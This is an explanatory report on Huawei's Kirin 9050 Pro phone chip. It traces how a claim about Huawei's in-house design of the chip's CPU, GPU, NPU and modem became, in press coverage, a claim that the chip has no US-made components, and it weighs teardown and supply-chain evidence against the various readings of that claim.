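# Huawei's claim that its Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip contains no US-made components

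## Huawei's phone chips and the US restrictions

The Kirin 9050 Pro is the main processor of the Mate XT 2, a folding smartphone that the Chinese company Huawei launched on 7 September 2026. On 15 September, Amir (2026) reported in *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* that Huawei says nothing in the chip comes from the United States.

Huawei, based in Shenzhen, makes phones and telecommunications equipment. The US government has restricted its access to American technology since 2019, and Huawei lost its chip manufacturer in 2020 because of the restrictions. It has since rebuilt its line of phone chips inside China, and the Kirin 9050 Pro is the newest. Such a chip can contain American parts, but it can also depend on American design software or manufacturing machines.

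### How a phone chip comes about

A modern phone runs on a system-on-chip (SoC), which combines the main processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU), a unit for AI calculations (NPU) and usually the modem that links the phone to the network. Huawei sells its phone SoCs under the name Kirin. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs them but has no factory to make them.

HiSilicon's engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software. They describe in code what the circuits should do, and the software turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The software then checks whether the layout will work once manufactured. This check uses a model of the transistors that a particular factory can make, so moving a design to another factory means redoing much of the work. Two of the leading suppliers of EDA software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American.

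The layout goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest in the world, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China. The foundry coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive material, projects the pattern for one layer onto it, etches that pattern, and repeats the process for each layer. It then cuts the finished wafer into dies, each a single piece of patterned silicon. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030, a chip from 2025, and found that its die covers about 140 square millimetres (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026).

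Foundries label each generation of their manufacturing technology, or process node, with a number such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". The number no longer measures any length on the chip, but a smaller number usually means smaller transistors, so more fit in the same area and each uses less power.

The wavelength of light a foundry uses largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and print much finer lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. A foundry without EUV can still make very fine lines through multi-patterning, which forms one layer in several steps, but each extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

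A die must be packaged before it can go into a phone. The package is a sealed unit that protects the die and connects it to the circuit board, and it often contains memory too. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found stacks of memory dies directly above the SoC die. Other manufacturers had made the memory, so the package, which people usually call "the chip", contained silicon from more than one company.

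### The Entity List and the loss of TSMC

On 16 May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of organisations to which exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), said it had reasonable cause to believe that Huawei had acted against US national security or foreign policy interests. It cited a 13-count indictment accusing the company of, among other things, supplying American goods and banking services to Iran without permission. The bureau also listed 68 affiliates, including HiSilicon, because it expected that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. Officials were to review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

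The listing restricted what American companies could ship to Huawei but did little about TSMC. Amir notes that Huawei declared its phones America-free that same year, while HiSilicon was still designing chips with American software and foreign foundries were still making them on American equipment. In May 2020, the U.S. Department of Commerce described this arrangement as a way around the controls in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. A phone could therefore be free of American parts while its processor depended on American technology for both design and manufacturing.

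The department closed that route on 15 May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The wider rule covered chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs on certain American equipment. Foundries had 120 days to deliver chips they had already started making. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce secretary, said that Huawei had responded to the Entity List with an "indigenization effort" that still relied on American technology. On 17 August the department extended the rule to foreign-made chips that Huawei had not designed but could buy through third parties (*Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*).

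The United States said it wanted to keep Huawei, which it regarded as a security threat, from using American technology. TechCentral reported in 2020 that US officials were also urging other governments to exclude Huawei, arguing that it would give data to the Chinese state for spying. Huawei denied this. Later controls extended well beyond Huawei. In 2022 the United States restricted EDA tools for advanced chips, and SMIC is not allowed to buy ASML's most advanced machines.

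Huawei "categorically" opposed the May 2020 rule. It said in a statement in Global Times' *US government's tightening ban is 'arbitrary and pernicious'* (2020) that it had followed all US rules since its listing and that the decision threatened the whole global industry. Its chairman, Guo Ping, told analysts that the business would "inevitably be affected" and that Huawei had increased its research spending and inventory in response to the pressure, according to TechCentral.

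To comply with the new rules, TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, its second-largest customer, after May and announced that shipments would end in mid-September, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020). On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, still forecast growth of more than 20% for the year in dollar terms, even after accounting for the rules.

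Huawei and Apple had been the first two customers for TSMC's 5 nm process, and no foundry in China had a process close to it. In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that its phones had "no chip supply" and called the end of the flagship Kirin chips a "huge loss" (Barrett, 2020, *The U.S. wanted to starve Huawei of chips. It's working*). The Kirin 9000, which came out that October in the Mate 40, was the last new flagship Kirin that TSMC made, though Huawei kept using it in phones launched in 2021.

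### From 4G chips to the Mate 60 Pro

Huawei had stockpiled chips before the deadline, but analysts expected the stock to run out early in 2021, according to NDTV (2020). In November 2020 the US government allowed Qualcomm, the American maker of Snapdragon phone chips, to sell Huawei a number of products, ABS-CBN News reported in *Qualcomm receives US permission to sell 4G chips to Huawei*. The phone chips Huawei got under this arrangement supported only 4G networks. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, expected a "limited impact" because buyers were already moving to 5G.

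Some P50 phones and the later Mate 50 and P60 used these 4G Snapdragons, according to PhoneArena's *SMIC, Huawei use DUV to create 6nm Kirin 9100*. For about two years, the controls made Huawei's flagship phones more dependent on US chips, because the company, which had previously designed its own processors, now bought them from Qualcomm under a US licence. Elsewhere in its products, Huawei was reducing its reliance on US parts. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in March 2023 that Huawei had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards in three years, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei Phone Teardown Reveals China Chip Advances*.

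Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale at the end of August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce secretary, who was in charge of the controls, was visiting China. The phone's specifications did not indicate how powerful its processor was, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to analyze them, opened the phone and found a new SoC, the Kirin 9000S. SMIC had made it on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm-class process, without EUV.

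American officials had thought China couldn't make a 7 nm chip, The Edge Malaysia reported. Their surprise is a little hard to understand, since Ahmad and Wagner's firm, SemiAnalysis, had written in 2022 that SMIC was already shipping chips made on its earlier 7 nm process. The new development was a flagship phone processor made on such a process in quantity. Huawei sold 1.6 million Mate 60 Pros in six weeks, according to *Huawei reportedly keeps getting advanced chips* (Lim, 2024).

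The change of foundry set Huawei back. The Kirin 9000S die was slightly larger than the Kirin 9000's, at 107 square millimetres against 105, but held fewer transistors because SMIC's process was coarser than TSMC's 5 nm. Huawei also reduced the number of NPU cores, which handle AI tasks, from three in the Kirin 9000 to two in its successors on SMIC's N+2 process. Ahmad and Wagner attribute this reduction to a need to save area.

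Huawei's Pura 70 phones, released in April 2024, used the Kirin 9010, a revised Kirin 9000S made on the same process. The chip mattered mainly because Huawei and SMIC had produced such a chip again. This was evidence against some experts' suspicion that the Mate 60 Pro was a one-off and that SMIC could not make such chips at scale.

The Kirin 9020 followed in the Mate 70 at the end of 2024, with a rearranged circuit layout and a die 15% larger than that of the previous year's chip. Reports had led people to expect a 5 nm chip, and Savov and Wu (2024), in *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*, saw the 9020 as a sign of trouble. A TechInsights analyst told them that the 9020 would be slower and less efficient than a chip made on TSMC's 2019 EUV-based 7 nm process.

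That verdict held for about a year, until the Kirin 9030 appeared in the Mate 80 series in late 2025. The chip used a new process, SMIC's third-generation N+3, which TechInsights called China's most advanced domestic chip manufacturing to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). The denser process let Huawei add a CPU core as well as graphics and AI cores without enlarging the die. Even so, Ahmad and Wagner found the top version, the Kirin 9030 Pro, about as fast as three-year-old Android flagships.

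### Why outsiders took the phones apart

Almost everything in this account of the chips after 2020 comes from teardowns, because Huawei did not disclose who made its processors or which process they used. For years it did not name the processors at its launches. Analysts bought the phones, removed the chips and cut through them. They then used an electron microscope to measure the spacing of transistors and wires, which differs between foundries' processes.

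Without such work, reports relied on rumour. Before the Mate 70 came out, PhoneArena described in some detail a 6 nm "Kirin 9100" that SMIC was supposedly making for the phone. The teardown found the 7 nm Kirin 9020 instead.

Teardowns show what a factory produced but only indirectly how, which limits their use in checking Huawei's 2026 claim. Ahmad and Wagner could tell from their cross-sections whether a layer had needed double or quadruple patterning, but they declined to say which layers of the TSMC chip they used for comparison had been printed with EUV light. A finished die also carries no record of the software its designers used. On both points, outsiders depend on what the companies disclose or on other evidence.

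Huawei declined to comment on its chips as recently as August 2025, so its reasons for silence can only be inferred. The most plausible is that details would have helped US officials decide what to restrict next. After the Mate 60 Pro was released, the Biden administration pressed the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to tighten their export controls and stop servicing chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. In 2024 the Commerce Department also revoked some of the remaining export licences for Huawei, reportedly including Qualcomm's (*Qualcomm and Intel can't sell chips to Huawei anymore, report claims*). TechInsights uncovered SMIC's role within days, but silence could still protect details that a microscope does not show, such as the names of equipment suppliers or the share of dies that worked.

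Huawei ended this silence gradually. In August 2025, a software update for its Pura 80 phones displayed the name Kirin 9020. *Huawei names Kirin 9020 in Pura 80, ending years of silence* (Ali, 2025) called this the first official confirmation of a high-end Kirin in roughly five years. Yu named the same chip on stage the following month but gave no technical details (TrendForce, 2025). At the launch of the Mate XT 2 in September 2026, he presented the Kirin 9050 Pro's processor cores and modem as Huawei's own designs. *华为Mate XT2亮出全自研核心芯片，日媒称已摆脱美国限制* (凤凰网, 2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, said this was the first such presentation in almost six years and that Huawei had not disclosed who supplied all of the phone's parts.

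## What was announced in September 2026

### The launch in Guangzhou

Huawei unveiled the Mate XT 2 in Guangzhou, China, on 7 September 2026. Richard Yu, chairman of the division that makes Huawei's phones, held it up on stage, as Lin reported in *Huawei Mate XT 2 debuts Kirin 9050 Pro built on Tau*. The phone has two hinges and opens into a tablet with a 10.2-inch screen. It went on sale in China on 12 September, starting at 19,999 yuan (about $2,980).

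Yu called the Kirin 9050 Pro "super fast, intelligent and cool" and the most powerful Kirin to date, according to China Daily's *High-end chip from Huawei released* (2026). The chip is the first to use LogicFolding, Huawei's name for splitting a processor's circuits between two stacked layers that work as one. He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip division, had presented the technique in May, when Huawei promised that Kirin chips would have it by the autumn. The company said the new phone was 42% faster overall than the previous year's Mate XTs.

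Yu also said that Huawei had developed the chip's Lingxi CPU, Maleoon GPU and Da Vinci NPU itself and that the modem was Huawei's Balong, according to the Chinese portal 凤凰网 (ifeng). The list that 凤凰网 reported does not cover the many smaller blocks in a phone SoC, such as the circuits that control the memory and process camera images.

Chinese media paid close attention to the launch event itself. Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) compared it with the Mate 40 launch six years earlier. Yu had already named the Kirin 9020 on stage in 2025, but that chip was almost a year old. In Guangzhou, Huawei described the main blocks of a processor that nobody had yet taken apart.

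The circumstances of the launch encouraged reporters to treat it as a story about independence. The Mate XT 2 runs HarmonyOS 7, Huawei's own operating system, and sends messages through BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. Executives said at the event that 85 million devices now ran Android-free versions of HarmonyOS, according to iGuRu.gr's *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro το νέο της chip χωρίς αμερικανική τεχνολογία* (2026). Apple was due to show its first folding iPhone two days later. Sales were probably a lesser concern, since folding phones make up only about 2% of the world market. Antipov (2026), in *Ни американского CPU, ни GPU, ни NPU*, thought Huawei chose a tri-fold phone for the chip's debut mainly to demonstrate its technology.

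### How "in-house" became "US-free"

Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, reported on the launch the same day. NewsNow's *Huawei News*, a page that collects headlines, listed the article as "Huawei unveils first triple-fold phone with 'US-free' core chips". Editors use quotation marks both for someone's exact words and for terms they do not want to vouch for, so the headline's quotation marks around "US-free" do not alone show that Huawei used the phrase.

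The next morning, 凤凰网 gave Nikkei's phrase in Chinese as core chips "not subject to US supply restrictions". It explained that Huawei had developed the CPU, GPU, NPU and modem, and that the foreign press had called the chips free of the restrictions on that basis. If this is right, Yu made a statement about the chips' design, and a reporter drew the conclusion about US restrictions.

Yu's statement is not enough to support that conclusion, because a chip designed in-house can still depend on American machines. It is also unclear why the word "first" applies, since the Mate XTs, the tri-fold phone of 2025, had a Kirin 9020 that HiSilicon had also designed and SMIC had also made in China. One possible explanation is that Huawei had never said publicly whose designs the older chip contained. If so, "first" describes a change in what Huawei disclosed at least as much as a change in the chip itself.

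凤凰网 cautioned that Nikkei's phrase mainly concerned the design and architecture of the core chips. It added that nobody could yet say the whole phone contained no American components, because some of its suppliers were still undisclosed. The portal's headline made a stronger claim, that Japanese media considered the phone to have shaken off US restrictions.

By 8 September the wording had changed. Antipov, writing for the Russian site SecurityLab, reported Huawei as declaring that it had developed the key computing blocks itself and that the chip contained no American technology. For the second claim he linked to an article on the British technology site The Register, and the article's web address includes the words "an entirely un-American chip". The Greek site iGuRu.gr published its report the same afternoon. Its report began by saying that Huawei claimed the processor uses no American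 technology. The next sentence said that, according to the company, the CPU cores, GPU and NPU use only Huawei's own designs. Neither site quoted anyone from Huawei about American technology.

A week later, on 15 September, Amir reported on the technology site TechRadar that Huawei says the chip is "entirely free of any US-made components". This claim is in one respect weaker than "no American technology", although it sounds stronger, because design software and etching machines are technology but not components of the finished chip.

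The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал summarised TechRadar's article the next day in *Huawei выпустила новый чип* (2026). Its only statement from Yu is that the chip is the most powerful Kirin in the company's history. The site recalled that Huawei had made a similar claim about a phone in 2019 and said it was unclear whether the new claim was true. The summary contains errors, such as saying that TSMC owns the rights to SMIC's N+3 process, so it is a weak source for the details of TechRadar's article.

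Bertonzin (2026), in *Huawei desafia os EUA com novo chip top para celular*, also attributed the claim to Huawei but treated it more carefully. He told his Brazilian readers that the chip's design might contain no American technology, but that this did not mean the whole production chain was free of foreign equipment.

Between 7 and 15 September, a statement about who designed four blocks of the processor became a statement about the origin of all its components.

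### Whether Huawei said it

Huawei's own publicity focused on the chip's design. In a press release of 28 September, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei releases world’s slimmest and largest foldable smartphone* (2026), the company credited the chip to engineers at HiSilicon. It said it had needed an alternative to ever smaller transistors sooner than expected because it was "faced with external restrictions". This explanation implies that Huawei worked around the restrictions, but not that it did so without American technology. Huawei also argued that phone buyers care about speed, not which process node a chip comes from. As Antipov noted, it had not disclosed the node at the launch.

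Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote that afternoon about the launch, covering the chip's stacked design, Huawei's record research spending of 121.38 billion yuan in the first half of the year, and the company's lead in the Chinese phone market. It did not mention American parts or US restrictions, although Chinese state media would have had good reason to celebrate a chip without American technology.

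China Daily mentioned the restrictions by citing Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecom industry association. Xiang saw the chip as a sign that Huawei's design skills were still advancing while its access to US-related chipmaking equipment remained constrained.

The most political account was in the Global Times, a state-run tabloid. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, quoted analysts who saw a milestone for China's "homegrown" chip industry, reached despite a US "technological crackdown". One analyst, Ma Jihua, said that Chinese phone chips had found another path to higher performance despite restrictions on advanced manufacturing. The reporters took the explanation of the stacked layers and the 42% figure from a release that Huawei had sent to the newspaper that day. "Homegrown" is a loose word here, because it fits a chip that Huawei designed in China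 whatever machines the factory used.

Independent reporters described the launch similarly. Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026) described the stacking as a way to bypass US export controls on manufacturing equipment. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, called access to advanced manufacturing a continuing challenge. Lin and TechNode both detailed Huawei's statements about the chip, but neither reported a promise that it was free of American technology.

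An announcement about the origin of parts would probably have looked more like the one Huawei made in November 2026, when it unveiled a desktop computer, the Qingyun HM650. Huawei reportedly claimed that local companies had manufactured 100 percent of the computer's components, according to Slashdot's *Huawei Says It's Made a 100% Chinese PC* (2026). Anyone who opens the machine can begin to check that claim. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei develops 'entirely Chinese' homegrown desktop PC system* pointed to a lingering Western supply chain.

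The evidence suggests that Huawei said it had designed the chip's CPU, GPU, NPU and modem, and that journalists added the words about the United States. The absence of those words from Xinhua and China Daily is not conclusive, because state media might have left out such a boast to avoid provoking new controls, and an executive may have said more to foreign reporters than he said on stage. Still, only the design claim should be attributed to Huawei unless a fuller quotation emerges. Yu was certainly not claiming that the restrictions had stopped mattering. Three weeks after the launch, he told reporters that Huawei still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

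### Five readings of the claim

Whoever first used the words, "US-free" can mean at least five things, and different evidence would refute each of them.

| Reading | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| No part is American-made | A die or another component in the package comes from an American company or factory |
| Huawei designed the chip | Huawei bought or licensed one of the main blocks from another company |
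| Nobody used American tools to make it | HiSilicon used American design software, or a factory used an American machine |
| US law does not reach it | A US export rule covers the chip even though a foreign factory made it |
| The US cannot cut off its supply | A decision in Washington could stop production, directly or through an allied government |

Yu's remarks in Guangzhou support the claim only as a statement about Huawei's design of the four blocks he named. Amir's wording refers to parts. The 8 September version, "No American technology", is the strictest, since it would require the parts, designs and tools all to come from outside the United States. Nikkei's phrase about supply restrictions could refer to the law or to Washington's practical power to stop production.

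The table counts a part as American if either the company or the factory is American, because even "American-made" is ambiguous. Qualcomm, for example, is an American company that relies on foundries, including some in Asia, to make its processors. Read literally, a Snapdragon made in Taiwan would not be US-made, and a phone built around one could pass as free of US-made components. Hardly anyone who reads the claim will understand it that way.

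If the claim means that Huawei designed the whole chip, it could be false even if the chip contains no American parts. For example, the chip would not be entirely Huawei's design if Huawei had licensed the CPU cores from Arm, a British company.

The chip in the Mate 60 Pro shows why it matters whether "no US-made components" also rules out US-made manufacturing tools. SMIC made the Kirin 9000S in China to HiSilicon's design, so the die was not an American-made part. But SMIC used machines from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, to make Huawei's advanced chip in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024), which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter.

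The US export rules of 2020 ended Huawei's supply of chips from TSMC, even though the dies were not made in the US.

A factory that already owns American tools can keep running them after new sales stop, at least until it needs spare parts or servicing that it cannot get elsewhere. So using American tools does not automatically give the US government control over a factory's production. Avoiding them does not guarantee a secure supply either. The US government has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, so it might be able to interrupt production of a chip made entirely on Dutch and Japanese equipment.

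## Whether any part of the chip is American-made

No published teardown appears to have found an American part in the Kirin 9050 Pro, but none appears to have identified the maker of every part. The biggest gap is the memory. Judging by older Huawei phones, it probably comes from South Korea or China, so the claim is probably true of the parts inside the chip's package, though it is harder to defend for the whole phone.

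### What counts as a component

People use "component" for things of very different sizes. The smallest is a circuit block, such as the GPU or the modem, which occupies one area of a die. A foundry prints all the blocks on a die together, so nobody can make the GPU in America and the rest in China. But a foreign company can still have designed a block, because companies license circuit designs.

A chip package can contain several dies made by different companies in different countries. The Kirin 9050 Pro splits its logic between two stacked dies, and Kirin packages usually hold memory as well. In the Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner found that the only silicon was the memory and the processor. The memory sat at the top on a thin laminate, above a layer of wiring that carries its signals around the processor. Below the wiring were the processor die and then a thicker base that connects everything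 to the circuit board.

The largest components are the separate chips on the phone's circuit board, which store files, manage power, amplify radio signals and sense movement. A modem can also be a separate chip, but in Huawei's recent flagships it is built into the Kirin.

Yu's statement at the launch was about the chip's blocks. TechRadar described the chip as free of US-made components, which most naturally refers to the dies in the package. Neither claim covers the rest of the circuit board.

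Memory complicates the question because Huawei buys it from other companies, and the same Kirin model can come with memory from different makers. Huawei could reasonably say the memory is not part of the Kirin, in which case only the origin of the two logic dies would matter. Including the memory makes the test stricter and fits how most people use the word "chip".

### The Mate 30 in 2019

Huawei launched the Mate 30 in September 2019, four months after the United States put the company on the Entity List. The Wall Street Journal reported that December that the Swiss bank UBS and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Japanese laboratory that takes electronics apart, had examined the phone and found no American parts. Huawei's "America-free" statement that year was about its 5G network equipment and not, as Amir wrote, about its phones. Huawei said it still preferred to buy American components for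 its phones.

They could see what Huawei had replaced. Earlier models had used audio chips from Cirrus Logic, a Texas company, and the Mate 30 used chips from NXP, a Dutch company. HiSilicon had also supplied power amplifiers, which strengthen the phone's radio signal before it reaches the antenna. Huawei had previously bought these from Qorvo and Skyworks, both American.

The examiners identified parts mainly by the company that sold them. NXP is Dutch but runs chip factories in Texas and Arizona, so its audio chip may have been made in the United States.

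They also could not see that the phone's processor, the Kirin 990, depended on American software and manufacturing equipment. That dependence let the United States cut off Huawei's chips in 2020, so building a phone without American parts gave Huawei very little protection.

### The first teardown of the Mate XT 2

Yang Changshun, a Chinese blogger known for taking phones apart, opened a Mate XT 2 in a livestream on the night of the launch. More than 100,000 people watched, according to *华为Mate XT 2全网首拆* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 快科技. He removed the screen, the main board and then the working memory, exposing the processor. This order suggests the memory sat on top of the processor, as in earlier Kirin chips.

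The processor was marked with the name HISILICON, the model code Hi36E0 and the number 2035-CN02. The name identifies the company that designed the chip but not the factory that made it. 快科技 did not name the makers of the memory, storage, radio or power chips.

A company can print what it likes on a chip package, and the number 2035 is a good reason to be careful with such markings. Chipmakers often print the year and week of packaging as four digits, so 2035 would mean week 35 of 2020, six years before the phone existed. The same digits appear on the Kirin 9000S, 9010, 9020 and 8000A, which all came out after 2020, so they are clearly not a true date for all these chips. One theory is that they commemorate the week when the restrictions hit Huawei's chip supply, but Huawei has not confirmed it.

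A livestream stopped at the processor, which is not surprising. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) also began there, identifying the chip and SMIC's N+3 process while the firm was still analysing the phone's radio system and power management. An early teardown that mentions no American parts may not have examined most of the phone's components.

Huawei used the Kirin 9050 Pro again in the Mate 90 series, which went on sale on 1 October. 林克 (2026) reported in *解码Mate90的“发布即开售* that the chip is in the Pro Max and more expensive models, starting with the version that has 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. No public teardown appears to have identified the makers of the other parts, including the memory, storage, radio and power chips, in either the Mate 90 series or the Mate XT 2.

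### Who could have made the memory

The Kirin 9030 Pro, the previous year's chip, is the best available comparison. In the version with 12 GB of memory, Ahmad and Wagner found two stacks of four dies from the South Korean company Samsung. Each die held 12 gigabits, so the eight make up the full 12 GB. Samsung has made this generation of memory in volume only since 2022, so the dies could not have come from a stockpile built before the 2020 restrictions.

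The 16 GB versions were less uniform, with some using Samsung memory and others using memory from the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). The CXMT package dated from week 45 of 2025 and also contained two stacks of four dies. To check the label, Ahmad and Wagner used X-rays to estimate the size of the dies, which was consistent with the known density of CXMT's manufacturing process, about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre.

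Two buyers of the same phone model could get memory from different countries, one from China and the other from a third country that isn't the US. Avoiding US parts is much easier than using only Chinese ones, but reports about Huawei often conflate the two.

There are only rumours about the Kirin 9050 Pro. Four days before the launch, 快科技's *华为最强芯片* (2026) repeated a blogger's claim that the chip would support LPDDR6, the newest standard for phone memory, and speculated that Huawei might buy this memory from CXMT. The article also wrongly predicted that the chip would appear first in the Mate 90.

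The guess about CXMT also looks doubtful, at least for the Mate XT 2. CXMT (长鑫存储) said in a statement on the night of Huawei's launch, *长鑫LPDDR6率先实现旗舰手机端首发量产*, that its LPDDR6 went first into a Xiaomi folding phone. Huawei could still have bought CXMT's older LPDDR5X memory, as it did for the Kirin 9030 Pro, or memory from a South Korean supplier.

The Kirin 9050 Pro is unlikely to contain American memory. Besides CXMT, the rumour article named Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as companies working on LPDDR6. Only Micron is American, and it needs a US licence to sell to Huawei. The teardowns of Huawei's recent flagships described here identified no Micron memory.

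The answer may vary from phone to phone. 林克 reported that Yu told Reuters higher memory prices had added about $200 to the average cost of a Huawei phone. That gives Huawei good reason to buy memory from more than one supplier, as it did for the 16 GB versions in 2025.

### The other chips in the phone

Earlier Huawei phones also suggest what the rest of the circuit board might contain. TechInsights took apart the Mate 60 Pro+ of 2023 and the tri-fold phone of 2025, and published lists of their parts in Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2024 and 2026). The table lists some of these parts and the country where each supplier is based.

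| Part | Mate 60 Pro+ (2023) | Tri-fold phone (2025) | Mate XT 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | HiSilicon, China | HiSilicon, China | HiSilicon, China |
| Working memory | SK Hynix, South Korea | No maker in the parts list | Not identified |
| Storage | SK Hynix, South Korea | SK Hynix, South Korea | Not identified |
| Radio chips | Maxscend and OnMicro, China | Maxscend, Vanchip and OnMicro, China | Not identified |
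| Power chips | HiSilicon and SGMicro, China | HiSilicon and SGMicro, China; Kinetic Technologies, United States | Not identified |
| Motion sensor | Bosch Sensortec, Germany | Bosch Sensortec, Germany | Not identified |

Huawei's progress is clearest in the radio chips. Before 2019 it depended on American companies for many of them, but by 2023 Chinese companies were supplying the amplifiers, switches and antenna tuners. CETC, a Chinese state-owned group, also made the satellite communication processor in the 2025 phone.

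Much less of the memory and storage was Chinese. TechInsights estimated that the 2025 phone's memory cost $69.09 and its SK Hynix storage $47.54, together more than the $90.12 it estimated for the Kirin 9020 processor.

The most relevant entry is Kinetic Technologies, a company based in San Jose, California. It supplied a minor part for Huawei's 2025 tri-fold phone, a small converter that raises the voltage for other components. If any part from an American company counts as American, that phone contained an American part. But the converter sits on the main board, outside the Kirin's package, so it does not count against a claim about the chip. The Mate XT 2 may or may not contain a similar converter.

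Some companies are hard to assign to one country, and a company's name alone does not show who owns it today. Both phones contain a voltage regulator from OmniVision, which began in California but has had Chinese owners since 2016. Its history is a weak reason to count it as American.

### The "entirely Chinese" desktop computer

Huawei claims that the components of its Qingyun HM650 desktop, which runs on the ten-core Kirin X90 processor, were manufactured in China. This is a stronger claim than "US-free". Tom's Hardware called it an open question whether the machines are truly domestic.

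The computer has 16 GB of LPDDR5 memory, which Tom's Hardware thought CXMT had "probably" made. That guess is reasonable, but LPDDR5 is an industry standard that South Korean and American companies also make, and no public teardown appears to have confirmed who made this memory. If Samsung made it, the computer could still be free of American parts, but calling it entirely Chinese would be misleading.

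A computer made entirely of parts "manufactured in China" could still contain foreign companies' chips. SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi, and Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an. Huawei could use either and truthfully say it was made in China. An American company's chip could also qualify, because Texas Instruments has a factory in Chengdu.

The Kirin 9050 Pro could contain no American parts and still not be entirely Chinese, if its memory came from a Samsung factory in South Korea.

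### What a teardown can prove

A teardown is good at identifying who made a marked part, especially when the analysts look beyond the package label. In the Kirin 9030 Pro, Ahmad and Wagner found the letters SEC, for Samsung Electronics, on the memory die itself. The factory prints die markings as part of the die's pattern, so they are much harder to change than text on a package.

Even a firm identification does not show how the part reached Huawei. The Samsung dies would look the same under a microscope whether they came directly from Samsung or through a distributor. Identifying a part also does not always show which of a company's factories made it.

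Finding one American part would disprove Huawei's claim, but proving the claim is harder because analysts usually open only a few phones and Huawei changes suppliers between versions. For example, iFixit's *Huawei Mate 40 Pro Teardown* found Samsung storage in that phone but cited another teardown that found Huawei-developed storage in the more expensive Pro+ and RS models. If analysts found no American parts in one Mate XT 2, the same might not be true of a version with more memory or one built six months later.

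Materials are harder to trace than chips. Analysts can identify the chemical elements in a sample by the X-rays it gives off, but copper from one supplier looks much like copper from another. The base of the Kirin 9030 Pro's package contains an insulating film named after Ajinomoto, the Japanese company that developed it. The film shows that the package relies on a Japanese invention, but not where the film's ingredients came from or whose machines applied it.

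Teardowns reveal little about the software used to design a chip. Chip designers build their circuits from a library of small standard pieces, and advanced foundries usually offer several libraries. Ahmad and Wagner found only one in the Kirin 9030, whereas a comparable TSMC process offers separate versions for saving space and for speed. They thought this probably reflected SMIC's smaller number of customers and the limits of China's own design software. If they are right, the single library suggests that HiSilicon worked without the full range of Western tools, but a shortage of customers could explain it equally well.

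## Who designed the chip, and with what software

Huawei very probably designed the main blocks of the Kirin 9050 Pro itself, but the CPU probably still runs an instruction set owned by the British company Arm. No public account appears to identify the software Huawei's engineers used.

### What "self-developed" can mean

Chinese reports call the chip's blocks 自研, or "self-developed". The word can refer to four different things.

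An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programs compiled for one instruction set do not run directly on a processor built for another. The core design is the arrangement of circuits that carries out the commands, and two companies can design very different cores for the same instruction set. Design software turns the core design into a layout that a factory can use to make the chip. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, even if they invented it independently.

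Apple designs its own CPU cores, but they run Arm's instruction set. Most people would still call the cores Apple's own. Yu's statement at the launch makes most sense as a similar claim about the Kirin's core designs.

### Arm's part in the Kirin chips

Arm, based in Cambridge, England, sells two main kinds of licence. One gives the customer a finished core design to put into its chip. The other, an architecture licence, gives the customer the specification for Arm's instruction set and lets its engineers design their own cores to run it.

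Huawei's Kirin 9000 of 2020 used Arm's Cortex-A77 and Cortex-A55 CPU cores and Arm's Mali GPU. With the Kirin 9000S in 2023, Huawei switched to its own TaiShan CPU cores and Maleoon GPU, according to Ahmad and Wagner. The TaiShan cores still use Arm's architecture.

Outsiders disagree about how complete this move was. According to PhoneArena's *More details are leaked about the chip*, the Kirin 9020 combined four TaiShan cores with four small Cortex-A510 cores from Arm. Ahmad and Wagner label the small cores as TaiShan too, but they had not taken apart a 9020 and relied on another analyst's photograph of the die, so their label is not conclusive.

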